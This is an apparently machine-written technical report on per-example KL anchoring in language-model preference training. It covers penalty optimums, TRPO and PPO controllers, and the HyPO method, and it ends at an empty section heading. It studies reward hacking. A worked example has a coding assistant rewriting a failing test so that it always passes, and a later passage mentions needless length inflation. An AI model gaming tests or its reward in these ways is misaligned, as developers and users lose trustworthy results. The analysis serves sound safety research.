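# Adaptive per-example KL anchoring: does loosening the reference penalty remove protection where a model's behavior changes most?

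## What the KL penalty protects, and what happens when it is halved on one prompt

KL anchoring keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself during further training. Developers use it after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then train the model toward responses that people prefer or that an automatic checker accepts, usually with a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the earlier version.

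The standard recipe applies the same KL penalty strength to every training example. Several newer methods vary the strength by example, and some weaken it where the reference model disagrees with the training signal. Weakening it there allows faster useful learning if the signal is right, but removes protection if the signal is wrong. The resulting harm may be concentrated in a small set of examples and barely change an average over the whole run.

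### Policy, reference model and reward

The policy is the model being trained. It defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is frozen and is usually a copy of the policy from the start of training.

Training also needs a score r(x, y) for each response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to their choices. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer instead. Either way, the score is a stand-in for the true quality of the response, which nobody observes directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls this true quality the gold reward and the fitted score the proxy reward. To measure both, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman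 and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in place of human judges and trains smaller proxy models on its labels. Over-optimization is the stage at which further training raises the proxy reward while the gold reward falls. Reward hacking is behavior that earns a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors.

An early experiment shows how easily the two rewards can diverge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to write summaries, using 60,000 human judgments. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of comparisons, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. The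 reward model had learned what labelers checked, which was only part of what makes a summary good.

### The penalty and its optimum

For one prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The sum is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural, and it is zero when the two distributions match. It weights each response by the policy's probability, so it becomes large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference model puts little, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If the policy moves all its probability onto one response, the sum is 0.7 nats when the reference model gave that response a probability of 0.5, and 6.9 nats when the reference model gave it 0.001.

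Training then maximizes the average, over prompts, of

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref),

where β is the penalty strength. For a single prompt the best policy has an exact form. Divide the objective by −β, which turns it into something to minimize: the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Define Z(x) as the sum over responses of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between the policy and one particular distribution, less log Z(x), and the policy has no influence on Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are the same. The optimum is therefore that distribution:

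π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. Dividing one response's probability by another's removes Z(x), and in logarithms the comparison is a plain sum:

log-odds under π* = log-odds under π_ref + (difference in reward)/β.

The calculation goes prompt by prompt, so nothing in the algebra requires β to be the same for all of them.

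### What the penalty is for

A reward model learns from a limited set of responses, which in the simplest setup all come from the starting model. Its scores for very different responses are extrapolations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a main reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate. The paper adds that the penalty preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. In Ziegler and colleagues' story-continuation tasks, labelers judged only style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. These are all examples of conservatism in the technical sense, which means staying close to known behavior where there is little evidence about the reward.

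According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty toward a reference model. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, compares runs with and without the penalty. Training was stable and the reward rose steadily with the penalty, but without it the variety of outputs collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. However, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large reasoning runs that trained successfully with no KL penalty, and describes the penalty as a "last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how much damage a flawed proxy can do but does not fix the proxy.

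The KL penalty has two more limits. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL regularization does not mitigate reward errors when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but still too common to ignore. The penalty also does not distinguish between good and bad departures from the reference model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as controlling how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

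### The same anchor inside DPO

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model. They rearranged the formula for π* to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) equals β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assumed the Bradley–Terry model, in which a labeler prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The prompt-only term cancels in the difference, so the policy can learn directly from preference pairs.

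The loss is easiest to read in the notation of Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. The policy margin Δθ is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, under the policy. The reference margin Δref is the same difference under the reference model. For one pair,

loss = −log σ( β · (Δθ − Δref) ).

The DPO loss has no explicit KL term. It anchors the policy through Δref, the reference model's margin between the preferred and rejected responses, by measuring how far the policy's margin has moved from it. With a larger β, a smaller movement is enough to account for a given preference, so the policy stays closer to the reference. When Δref is negative, the reference model gives the rejected response the higher probability. This report calls such a case a disagreement pair (Yuan and colleagues write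 "pessimistic"). On a disagreement pair, the policy starts with a deficit, and the DPO loss can fall much of the way before the policy makes the preferred response more likely than the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues' method, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), removes this feature.

### Varying the anchor over time, by batch and by example

Researchers use "adaptive KL" for several different things, and only some of them bear on the question of who loses protection.

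The oldest kind of adaptive anchoring varies the anchor over training time. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes raised or lowered β during a run to hold the divergence near a target. Another method periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives that, in the limit, the optimum after k rounds is the same as under a penalty of β/k. The equivalence is imperfect in practice, since the same paper found a significantly higher true reward with resets than with a lower β. Both methods apply the same penalty to every prompt at any given moment.

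Other methods adjust β by batch. β-DPO, for example, computes one β from the statistics of a batch of preference pairs, as Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*. The strength of a pair's anchor then depends partly on which other pairs are in its batch.

Per-example anchoring sets the penalty strength separately for each prompt, pair or token. ε-DPO, by Lee and colleagues, gives each preference pair its own β. HyPO leaves β unchanged but drops the reference margin from disagreement pairs. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the reference penalty only to tokens whose advantage is exactly zero. The advantage is the training signal's estimate of how much better or worse than expected a choice was, so the penalty is absent wherever that signal changes the policy.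 Developers of large models also vary the penalty, but more coarsely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different subject areas benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results for mathematics.

Per-example methods do not have to loosen the penalty. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate elements on a screen, multiplies β by each response's reward divided by the maximum reward, on the view that high-reward responses are the most likely to cause over-optimization. This scaling gained 1.8% over the best fixed β.

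### One prompt, worked through

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass. The assistant can repair the program, which is the honest answer, or rewrite the test so that it always passes, which is the exploit. The reference model gives the honest answer probability 0.999 and the exploit 0.001. The proxy is a script that runs the test and adds a bonus for short changes. It scores the honest answer 1.0 and the exploit 1.5. The gold reward is 1 for the honest answer and 0 for the exploit.

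Under the reference model, the log-odds of the exploit are log(0.001/0.999), or −6.9. The difference in proxy reward is 0.5. At β = 0.1, the training signal adds 0.5/0.1 = 5 to the log-odds, raising them to −1.9. The exploit is much more common than before, but it is still the minority response. Halving β doubles the added term to 10 and raises the log-odds to +3.1.

| | Probability of the exploit | KL on this prompt (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward |
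|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 12.9% | 0.51 | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 95.7% | 6.43 | 1.48 | 0.04 |

The jump is so large because β sits inside an exponent. Halving β raises the multiplier on the exploit's odds from e⁵, about 148, to e¹⁰, about 22,000. The two answers are equally likely at β ≈ 0.072, and halving the penalty takes β below that value, which makes the exploit the more likely answer. β enters the optimum only through r/β, so halving it on a prompt has the same effect as doubling every proxy reward on that prompt, including any errors in those rewards.

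These magnitudes are realistic. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts, and in their style tasks they steered the divergence to 6 or 10 nats. They scaled rewards to a standard deviation of one, so a gap of 0.5 would have been half a standard deviation. The example does idealize the training, however. It assumes that the policy reaches the optimum, while theirs was still well short of it after two million samples, though more training made up most of the difference. The example also treats each prompt as separate, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so a change on one prompt can affect behavior on others, and the other prompts can limit that change.

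Suppose a developer has many prompts like this one and halves β on 5% of them. On those prompts, the policy goes from mostly honest to almost always cheating, and they account for 40% of the total divergence and 28% of the exploits. The averages over all prompts don't look alarming, however. Average divergence rises from 0.51 nats to 0.95 × 0.51 + 0.05 × 6.43 = 0.81 nats, and mean proxy reward rises from 1.06 to 1.09. Aouad and colleagues define their KL budget as an average over prompts, as is usual, so a budget of one nat would allow the run with or without the change.

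The same arithmetic also gives a reason to worry less. Lowering β slightly on every prompt, to about 0.092, would also have produced an average divergence of 0.81 nats. The exploit rate would then have been 18.6% on every prompt, compared with 17.1% overall in the run with the loosened minority. Uneven loosening therefore produced slightly fewer exploits for the same average divergence, because each further increase in exploit probability takes more divergence as that probability nears one. When all prompts are alike, loosening a few of them concentrates exploits on those prompts without raising the total above what an even penalty with the same average divergence would produce. For the total to be higher, the loosened prompts have to differ from the rest in some unfavorable way.

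### The same numbers as a capability gain

This example replaces the coding request with a hard mathematics problem. The reference model gives a common wrong answer probability 0.999 and the correct answer 0.001. The proxy rewards are again 1.0 for the first answer and 1.5 for the second, but the gold rewards are now 0 and 1.

Every other figure stays the same. At β = 0.1 the policy gives the correct answer 13% of the time, and at β = 0.05 it does so 96% of the time, again with a KL divergence of 6.4 nats from the reference. The mean gold reward on the prompt rises from 0.13 to 0.96. Here the reference model was wrong, and the standard penalty kept the policy wrong too. The experience with mathematics in *DeepSeek-V3.2* fits this case, probably because a program can often check the final answer, which leaves less room for the proxy reward to differ from the gold reward.

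The reference probabilities, the proxy scores and β are identical in the two stories, so no rule that uses only those quantities can distinguish them. Such a rule can still raise the average gold reward if the proxy ranks the answers correctly often enough. In this example, loosening a prompt gains 0.83 of gold reward if the ranking is correct and loses 0.83 if it is wrong, so the proxy only has to be right on more than half of the loosened prompts. If an exploit does ten times as much harm as a correct answer does good, loosening does more harm than good once the ranking is wrong on more than one loosened prompt in eleven.

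### What has to be true for loosening to concentrate harm

Loosening the penalty removes protection where it is most needed only if three conditions all hold. The first is that the loosened examples contain more reward or label errors than the others. A reference model may give the preferred response a low probability because it lacks the skill to produce it, or because the label is mistaken and the other response was better. A rule that selects examples where the reference model disagrees with the label will select both kinds. If errors are no more common among the selected examples than elsewhere, the rule allows more divergence on some examples than on others, but doesn't concentrate it where the proxy is least reliable.

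To remove protection, loosening the penalty must also move the policy substantially further on those examples, and it might not. With a proxy gap of 0.1 instead of 0.5, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exploit rate only from 0.27% to 0.73%, which hardly matters. If the gap is 0.5 but the reference model already chose the exploit 10% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.1 exploits on 94% of attempts, with a divergence of only 2 nats, so a weaker penalty can do little further harm. *GuirlVG* makes the related point that the KL penalty need not grow with reward when the original model already gives the high-reward response a high probability. The copying summarizer may be an example, since GPT-2 copied some of the time before any reward training. The extra danger comes from exploits between these extremes, which the standard penalty suppresses and the weaker one allows. Divergence is also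 an imperfect measure of movement because, as Gao and colleagues note, a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially within a small KL budget.

The last condition is that no other check catches the result. Held-out tests, a second reward model, human review or an early stop could catch it, if someone looks in the right place and acts on what they find. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* measured divergence on a separate set of 170 examples every ten training steps, but compared it with the threshold only after training, and crossing the threshold would not have stopped the run. A check can also miss the problem by sampling too broadly. In the coding example, a reviewer who read 200 responses drawn at random would find about 34 exploits, compared with about 26 under the uniform penalty, and chance alone could explain that gap. Ten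 responses from the loosened prompts would include nine or ten exploits.

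## Trust regions and adaptive controllers: limiting average change for the whole run

Limiting average divergence is an older practice than preference training for language models. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) proved a guarantee that depends on the largest divergence at any state, then built an algorithm that limits the average across states. A state is whatever the policy sees before it acts, which for a language model is the prompt plus the text generated so far.

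### The guarantee and the average that replaced it

TRPO estimates how well a changed policy would do from data that the old policy produced. It averages the advantage of the new policy's choices over the states that the old policy visited. This estimate, called the surrogate, does not account for the different states that the new policy will reach. It is accurate for very small steps, but it cannot be used to determine how large a step is safe. The trust region is the neighborhood of the old policy in which the surrogate is accurate enough to use.

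The proof pictures the two policies acting side by side and choosing the same action except with probability at most α at any state. The surrogate accounts correctly for their first disagreement. Its error comes from later disagreements, after the first has led to a different state, so the error grows with α². Here α is the largest total variation distance between the policies at any state, meaning half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. Its square never exceeds the largest KL divergence, which gives

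return of new policy ≥ surrogate estimate − C · max over states of KL(π_old ‖ π_new),

with C = 4εγ/(1−γ)². The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, and ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side at every step never lowers the true return, provided it knows the advantages exactly.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the constant C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of 0.01 at a single state lowers the guaranteed return by 396. A penalty this large allows only tiny steps, so Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a hard limit, δ. Limiting the divergence at every state would require one constraint per state, which is impractical to solve and hard to estimate from samples, so TRPO limits the average KL divergence over the states that the old policy visits.

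The paper compared the two limits on only one task, balancing a pole on a cart. Learning was somewhat slower with the limit on the maximum, and the paper concluded that limiting the average has a similar effect. This is weak evidence about language models. The cart-pole policy had only six parameters, so its behavior could hardly change sharply in one state and stay fixed in the others.

Language-model researchers still make the same substitution. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) states the guarantee in terms of the maximum. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states it with a maximum over prompts, then replaces that maximum with a batch average to make the problem tractable.

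### What an average limit leaves unprotected

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves with a short example that no limit on the average KL divergence can bound the maximum. Suppose two policies have a KL divergence of 1 in one context, which occurs with probability p, and agree everywhere else. The maximum is 1 however rare the context is, while the average is p, which can be arbitrarily small. The limit used in TRPO's robot experiments, δ = 0.01, would permit a divergence of 10 nats on a context that occurs once in a thousand. That is more than the coding assistant needed to go from mostly honest to almost always cheating.

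An average KL limit protects the average return. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) both use such a limit to bound the worst-case loss of performance. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a version for language models, in which the surrogate's error is at most four times the largest possible reward times the expected total variation, summed over the tokens of a response. A rare context can lower the average return only in proportion to how often it occurs. Developers who care about average performance can accept this, but it provides little reassurance if a rare failure would be very harmful.

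The theorem also guarantees improvement only in the reward used for training, which may be a proxy. In the coding example, moving toward the exploit raises the proxy reward, so it counts as improvement. Even a strict limit on the maximum would only slow that movement, because each update starts a new trust region around the latest policy.

The bounds are also loose for long responses. Li and colleagues consider a 4,096-token response with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token and a reward between 0 and 1. The classical bound on the surrogate's error is 1,677. Their own bounds reduce it to 4.1 at best, which is still larger than the reward's full range.

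### Two controllers for β

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simpler successor to TRPO. One variant keeps the KL penalty and adjusts its strength after each policy update. It measures the average KL divergence d between the old and new policies and compares it with a target:

- if d > 1.5 × target, double β;
- if d < target / 1.5, halve β;
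- otherwise, leave β alone.

Suppose β is 1 and the target is 0.01 nats. If the measured divergence is 0.02, it exceeds 0.015, so β becomes 2 for the next update. If the divergence is 0.012, β stays at 1, and if it is 0.005, β drops to 0.5.

This variant scored 0.74 at its best target on seven simulated robotics tasks, compared with 0.72 for the best fixed β. Scores were scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO's other variant, which clips the ratio of new to old probability for each sampled action, scored 0.82 and became the standard version.

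Ziegler and colleagues needed a controller for a different reason. Runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different divergences from the original model, which made them hard to compare. Their rule changes β in proportion to the relative error:

e = (measured KL − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2;

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

If the target KL is 6 nats and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which the rule clips to 0.2. A β of 0.1 then becomes 0.102. Each step can change β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. That is still quick if the rule runs once per batch, since the style tasks had about 1,950 batches.

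Both controllers set a single β based on the policy's average change across prompts. They raise β when that average is above the target and lower it when the average is below. If most prompts produce little change in the policy, the average stays low and β falls for every prompt, including the few where the proxy rewards an exploit.

### Movement already made and movement still wanted

A controller strengthens the anchor after a large divergence has occurred. Disagreement-based loosening does the opposite, weakening the anchor in advance so that the policy can make a large change that training requires. HyPO, for instance, loosens the anchor on disagreement pairs, where the policy has to reverse the reference model's ranking.

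Running both at once does not resolve the conflict. Suppose β is halved on 5% of the earlier coding prompts, and a controller adjusts β to hold average divergence at its original 0.51 nats. The loosened prompts always get half the controller's β. At the optimum, the controller has raised β from 0.1 to about 0.115. The exploit rate on the ordinary prompts falls from 12.9% to 7.3%, but on the loosened prompts it is 86%. The overall exploit rate is 11.2%, lower than before the loosening, and average divergence is on target, yet the loosened prompts have almost no protection left. The controller meets its target by keeping the model closer to the reference on the ordinary prompts, which also prevents any useful learning there that required more divergence.

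### The previous policy and the starting model

The two controllers also measure divergence from different policies. PPO's penalty, like TRPO's limit, keeps each update reliable by holding the new policy near the one that generated the latest data. That anchor moves with every update, so many small permitted steps can still take the model far from where it started. Ziegler and colleagues measured divergence from the fixed original model, so their penalty limits total drift. Language-model training often uses both kinds of anchor.

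He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the two anchors increasingly conflict. As the current policy π_t leaves the starting model π_0, the region close to both shrinks, and good policies may lie outside it. Their objective replaces the separate limits with a weighted sum of two penalties:

E[advantage] − β · ( α · KL(π‖π_0) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖π_t) ).

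The weight α here is unrelated to the α in TRPO's proof. The sum is equivalent to a single KL penalty toward a blended reference model proportional to π_0^α · π_t^(1−α), so the reference moves partway with the policy.

On a helpfulness task, a judge model preferred responses from PPO with both penalties to the starting model's responses 88.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for standard PPO. The paper's simpler algorithm, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), averaged 92.4% over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for the strongest baseline.

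The same paper has the most direct evidence here of what the fixed anchor does. Lowering α raised performance and made responses longer. At α = 0, only the anchor to the current policy remained. It kept updates small, but He and colleagues still saw reward hacking, with responses growing needlessly long and 8% lacking the marker that ends a response.

This follows from the optimum of each round, which is proportional to π_0^α · π_t^(1−α) · exp(advantage/β). If training settles, the new policy equals π_t, and cancelling the common factor leaves a policy proportional to π_0 · exp(advantage/(αβ)). This is the ordinary KL-penalized optimum with strength αβ. If the scale of the advantages stays fixed, the anchor to the current policy affects how fast training reaches this optimum but not the optimum itself. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, two of the values in the paper's experiments, the lasting penalty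 toward the starting model has a strength of only 0.005, and at α = 0 it is zero.

DAR also varies its anchoring by response, tightening it for responses that have become more likely than they were under the starting model. It weights each sampled response by (π_0/π_t)^α, among other factors. With α = 0.1, a response that has become 100 times as likely keeps only 63% of its weight in the next update. A disagreement rule would loosen the anchoring on such a response if it was unlikely under the reference model and was labeled as preferred.

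### Limits on single tokens and whole responses

Recent work on language models has moved from average limits back toward local ones, mostly to keep training stable. PPO's clipping is already local in a sense. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that PPO's clipped gradient exactly matches that of a KL penalty whose coefficient varies by sample and jumps at the edge of the trust region. PPO has therefore long used per-example anchoring, though toward the previous policy, with a stronger anchor for samples that have moved too far.

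However, clipping depends only on the token that the policy sampled. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.81, inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, although 19% of the probability has moved to other tokens. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100 and triggers clipping, although hardly any probability has moved. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), instead limits an estimate of the divergence at each token. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) explains that DPPO blocks an update only if the policy is already outside the trust region and the update would push it further out.

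*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) enforces a KL limit at each token by projecting the new distribution back to the edge of the permitted region. Very few tokens exceed the limit, so an average would hide them, but Becker and colleagues describe them as highly relevant. Projection improved success rates over clipping by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in code. It affected about as many tokens as clipping did, so the gain did not come from restraining more of them. A looser limit worsened final results, while a tighter one only slowed learning.

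Li and colleagues are stricter and discard any response that contains a token over the limit. They also tried limiting the average KL divergence within each response. Either rule alone kept training stable when its limit was strict. With looser limits, only the combination worked, because the per-token limit catches outliers and the average limit catches accumulated drift.

Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared these rules on four Qwen3 models. Their method, CPPO, limits early tokens more tightly than late ones, because an early change affects everything after it, and tightens the limit further as drift accumulates along a response. An average over the finished response would let later tokens that changed little offset a large early deviation. The baseline is GRPO, a PPO variant that scores each response against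 others to the same prompt. The figures are the percentage of competition mathematics problems solved.

| Limit on divergence | 1.7B | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping (GRPO) | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Same limit at every token (DPPO) | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
| Maximum within a response (Li and colleagues) | 25.2 | 9.7 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Average within a response (Li and colleagues) | 26.9 | 11.7 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
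| Position and accumulated drift (CPPO) | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The rule closest to the original theorem did worse than the average rule on all four models, and worse than plain clipping on two. Response length is one likely reason. Li and colleagues note that a longer response has more chances to break a per-token limit, so their rule rejects long chains of reasoning more often, and the 30B model had the longest responses. Worst-case protection can therefore reduce capability considerably when one bad token makes the rule reject the whole response.

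All of these methods anchor to the policy that generated the data, and the experiments measure accuracy on problems with checkable answers. The results are evidence about stability and capability, but the experiments do not test how well a local limit would work when the reward is flawed.

In one ablation, Mao and colleagues kept CPPO's set of looser and tighter token limits but assigned them to positions at random, and accuracy fell. The gain therefore depended on placing the looser limits late in the response, where a deviation has less text left to affect, and not just on having uneven limits. Disagreement with the reference model is a different criterion, because it selects the examples that need the largest change, regardless of how much harm a mistake there would do.

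## HyPO: ignoring the reference model on pairs where it disagrees with the label

HyPO is the simplest case of disagreement-based loosening. It drops the reference margin from pairs where the reference model disagrees with the label and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. Yuan and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026 as a fix for a fault in DPO.

### Premature satisfaction

DPO learns from each pair in proportion to a gradient weight,

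w = σ( −β · (Δθ − Δref) ).

The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy and the reference model are the same, and it shrinks as the policy margin rises above the reference margin. Yuan and colleagues give an example with β = 1 and Δref = −3, so the reference model assigns the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the preferred one. If training raises the policy margin to −1, the policy still assigns the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. But its margin is already 2 nats above the reference margin, so the weight has dropped to σ(−2), or 0.12. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction, because learning on the pair nearly stops while the ranking is still wrong.

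An earlier paper, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), found that DPO rarely reverses the ranking of a pair, partly because the loss must first fall very low. In the example, it starts at 0.69 and has to fall to 0.05 before the model rates the two responses equally. With a worse reference margin, it has to fall further. The ranking accuracy of many leading models was 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect training on their objective would have achieved.

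HyPO replaces Δref with max(0, Δref):

loss = −log σ( β · (Δθ − max(0, Δref)) ).

In the example, HyPO sets the reference margin to 0, which raises the weight to σ(1), or 0.73, six times the weight under DPO. The weight falls below one half only when the policy ranks the pair as the label does. If the reference model agrees with the label, HyPO gives the same weight as DPO.

### Nearly half of the pairs

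Yuan and colleagues measured reference margins on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs, for three versions of Llama-3-8B. About 45% of the margins were negative even for the strongest version, which had already been preference-trained with SimPO, a method that uses no reference model.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, found almost the same share, 45.5%, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a different set of responses. They counted pairs whose reward difference is too small to reverse the reference model's ranking at β = 0.1. This is nearly the same as counting disagreement pairs, because the reward difference in their data amounted to only 0.2 nats on average, while the reference margins had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats.

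A reference model that ranked responses at random would disagree with half of the labels, so a rate of 45% suggests that many of these disagreements have little to do with quality. Length probably explains some of them. The margin sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, and Yuan and colleagues did not correct for length when they counted disagreements. If each token lowers a response's log-probability by half a nat, 60 extra tokens lower it by 30 nats, regardless of quality. When the reference model disagrees with the label, the label will therefore tend to favor the longer response. Loosening the reference penalty on these pairs is risky because writing more is a familiar way to please a judge without giving a better answer.

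HyPO thus loosens the anchoring on a very large group of pairs, but very little for a pair with a reference margin of −1 and a great deal for one at −100. If the margins followed a bell curve centered on zero with the spread that Yang and colleagues measured, the average disagreement pair would have a margin of about −37 nats. The tenth of disagreement pairs with the most negative margins would account for about a quarter of the group's total margin.

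### How much further the policy moves

The cost of the change in extra movement follows from the loss. (Yuan and colleagues define β at one point as the inverse of the penalty strength, which conflicts with the rest of their derivation. The figures here keep β as the penalty strength.)

Suppose a fraction p of labels favor one response over another, and the reference margin for that ordering is negative. Write z for β · (Δθ − Δref). The average DPO loss on the pair is

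−p · log σ(z) − (1 − p) · log σ(−z).

Its slope with respect to z is σ(z) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(z) = p. That means z = log(p/(1 − p)), a quantity called logit(p). The two optima are therefore

DPO: Δθ = Δref + logit(p)/β;

HyPO: Δθ = logit(p)/β.

On these pairs, HyPO moves the margin exactly |Δref| further than DPO does. With p = 0.9 and β = 0.1, DPO raises the margin by about 22 nats. If Δref = −30, DPO ends near −8, so the model still assigns higher probability to the response that 90% of labels reject. HyPO ends near +22, a change of 52 nats.

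On this pair, HyPO moves the model 30 nats further toward the preferred response than DPO does, although 8 nats would have been enough to make the two responses equally likely. With 90% of labels favoring the preferred response, HyPO reaches an endpoint that DPO would reach only if more than 99% did.

The formula for HyPO is simplified in that it doesn't count the minority labels separately. Those labels favor the response that the reference model also favors, so their reference margin is +30 and HyPO keeps it. Counting them separately would move the endpoint back a little when the labels mostly agree, and much more when they are split.

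| Share of labels favoring the response | DPO | HyPO, simple formula | HyPO, counting minority labels separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −30 | 0 | −15 |
| 70% | −21.5 | +8.5 | +3.5 |
| 90% | −8 | +22 | +21 |
| 99% | +16 | +46 | +46 |

The top row is the most troubling because its labels are evenly split and so carry no information about which response is better. DPO leaves the policy where it started, but HyPO still moves it 15 nats away from the reference model.

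These endpoints are idealized, because preference datasets usually hold only one label per pair. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows and has no finite optimum, so how far the policy moves depends on the length of training, the learning rate and the influence of other pairs. A change in margin also differs from a change in KL divergence. The margin compares two particular responses, and a long response has a tiny probability under any model, so a policy could shift the log-odds between two such responses by 30 nats while its usual output on that prompt hardly changed. The margin and the KL divergence moved together in the coding example only because there were just two possible answers.

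### A fault in DPO, or the penalty doing its job?

DPO's endpoint of −8 is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Yang and colleagues accept that when reinforcement learning keeps the reference model's ranking, it has made the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. They still regard keeping that ranking as a failure of DPO, which is meant to make the policy agree with human preferences.

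Which view is right depends on how reliable the reference model is. The optimum adds the reference model's log-odds, as a prior, to the evidence from the labels. HyPO keeps the prior when it supports the label and discards it when it contradicts the label, so its errors all come from giving the labels too much weight. Yuan and colleagues justify this by arguing that a reference model that prefers the rejected response is misleading, but that is true only when the label is right.

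Yang and colleagues derived nearly the same loss from a different starting point. They maximized reward under a KL penalty while requiring the policy to rank every training pair as labeled, by at least a set margin. The exact solution depends on the true reward differences, which are unknown, so they assumed the worst case, a difference of zero. The resulting loss is algebraically identical to a smoothed version of HyPO that Yuan and colleagues also describe. The worst-case assumption explains the overshoot in the example. Under it, the method moves the policy enough to reverse the ranking even without the labels' contribution, which then adds another 22 nats. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested this version experimentally.

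They did test what happens when the reference model is deliberately made bad. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the resulting model as both the starting point and the reference. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed baseline, DPO scored between 15% and 17%, while their main method, Constrained Preference Optimization, scored between 24% and 28%. This method requires a larger margin than DPO on every pair, especially where the reference model assigns the responses low probability. So a weaker anchor brings a large gain when the reference model is known to be wrong.

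Their direct test of HyPO's rule is less encouraging. On the unmodified model, DPO with a clipped reference margin scored 23.9%, while Constrained Preference Optimization scored 34.0%. The comparison has no score for unclipped DPO under the same judge, so it does not show whether clipping helped or hurt.

### The gain from clipping alone

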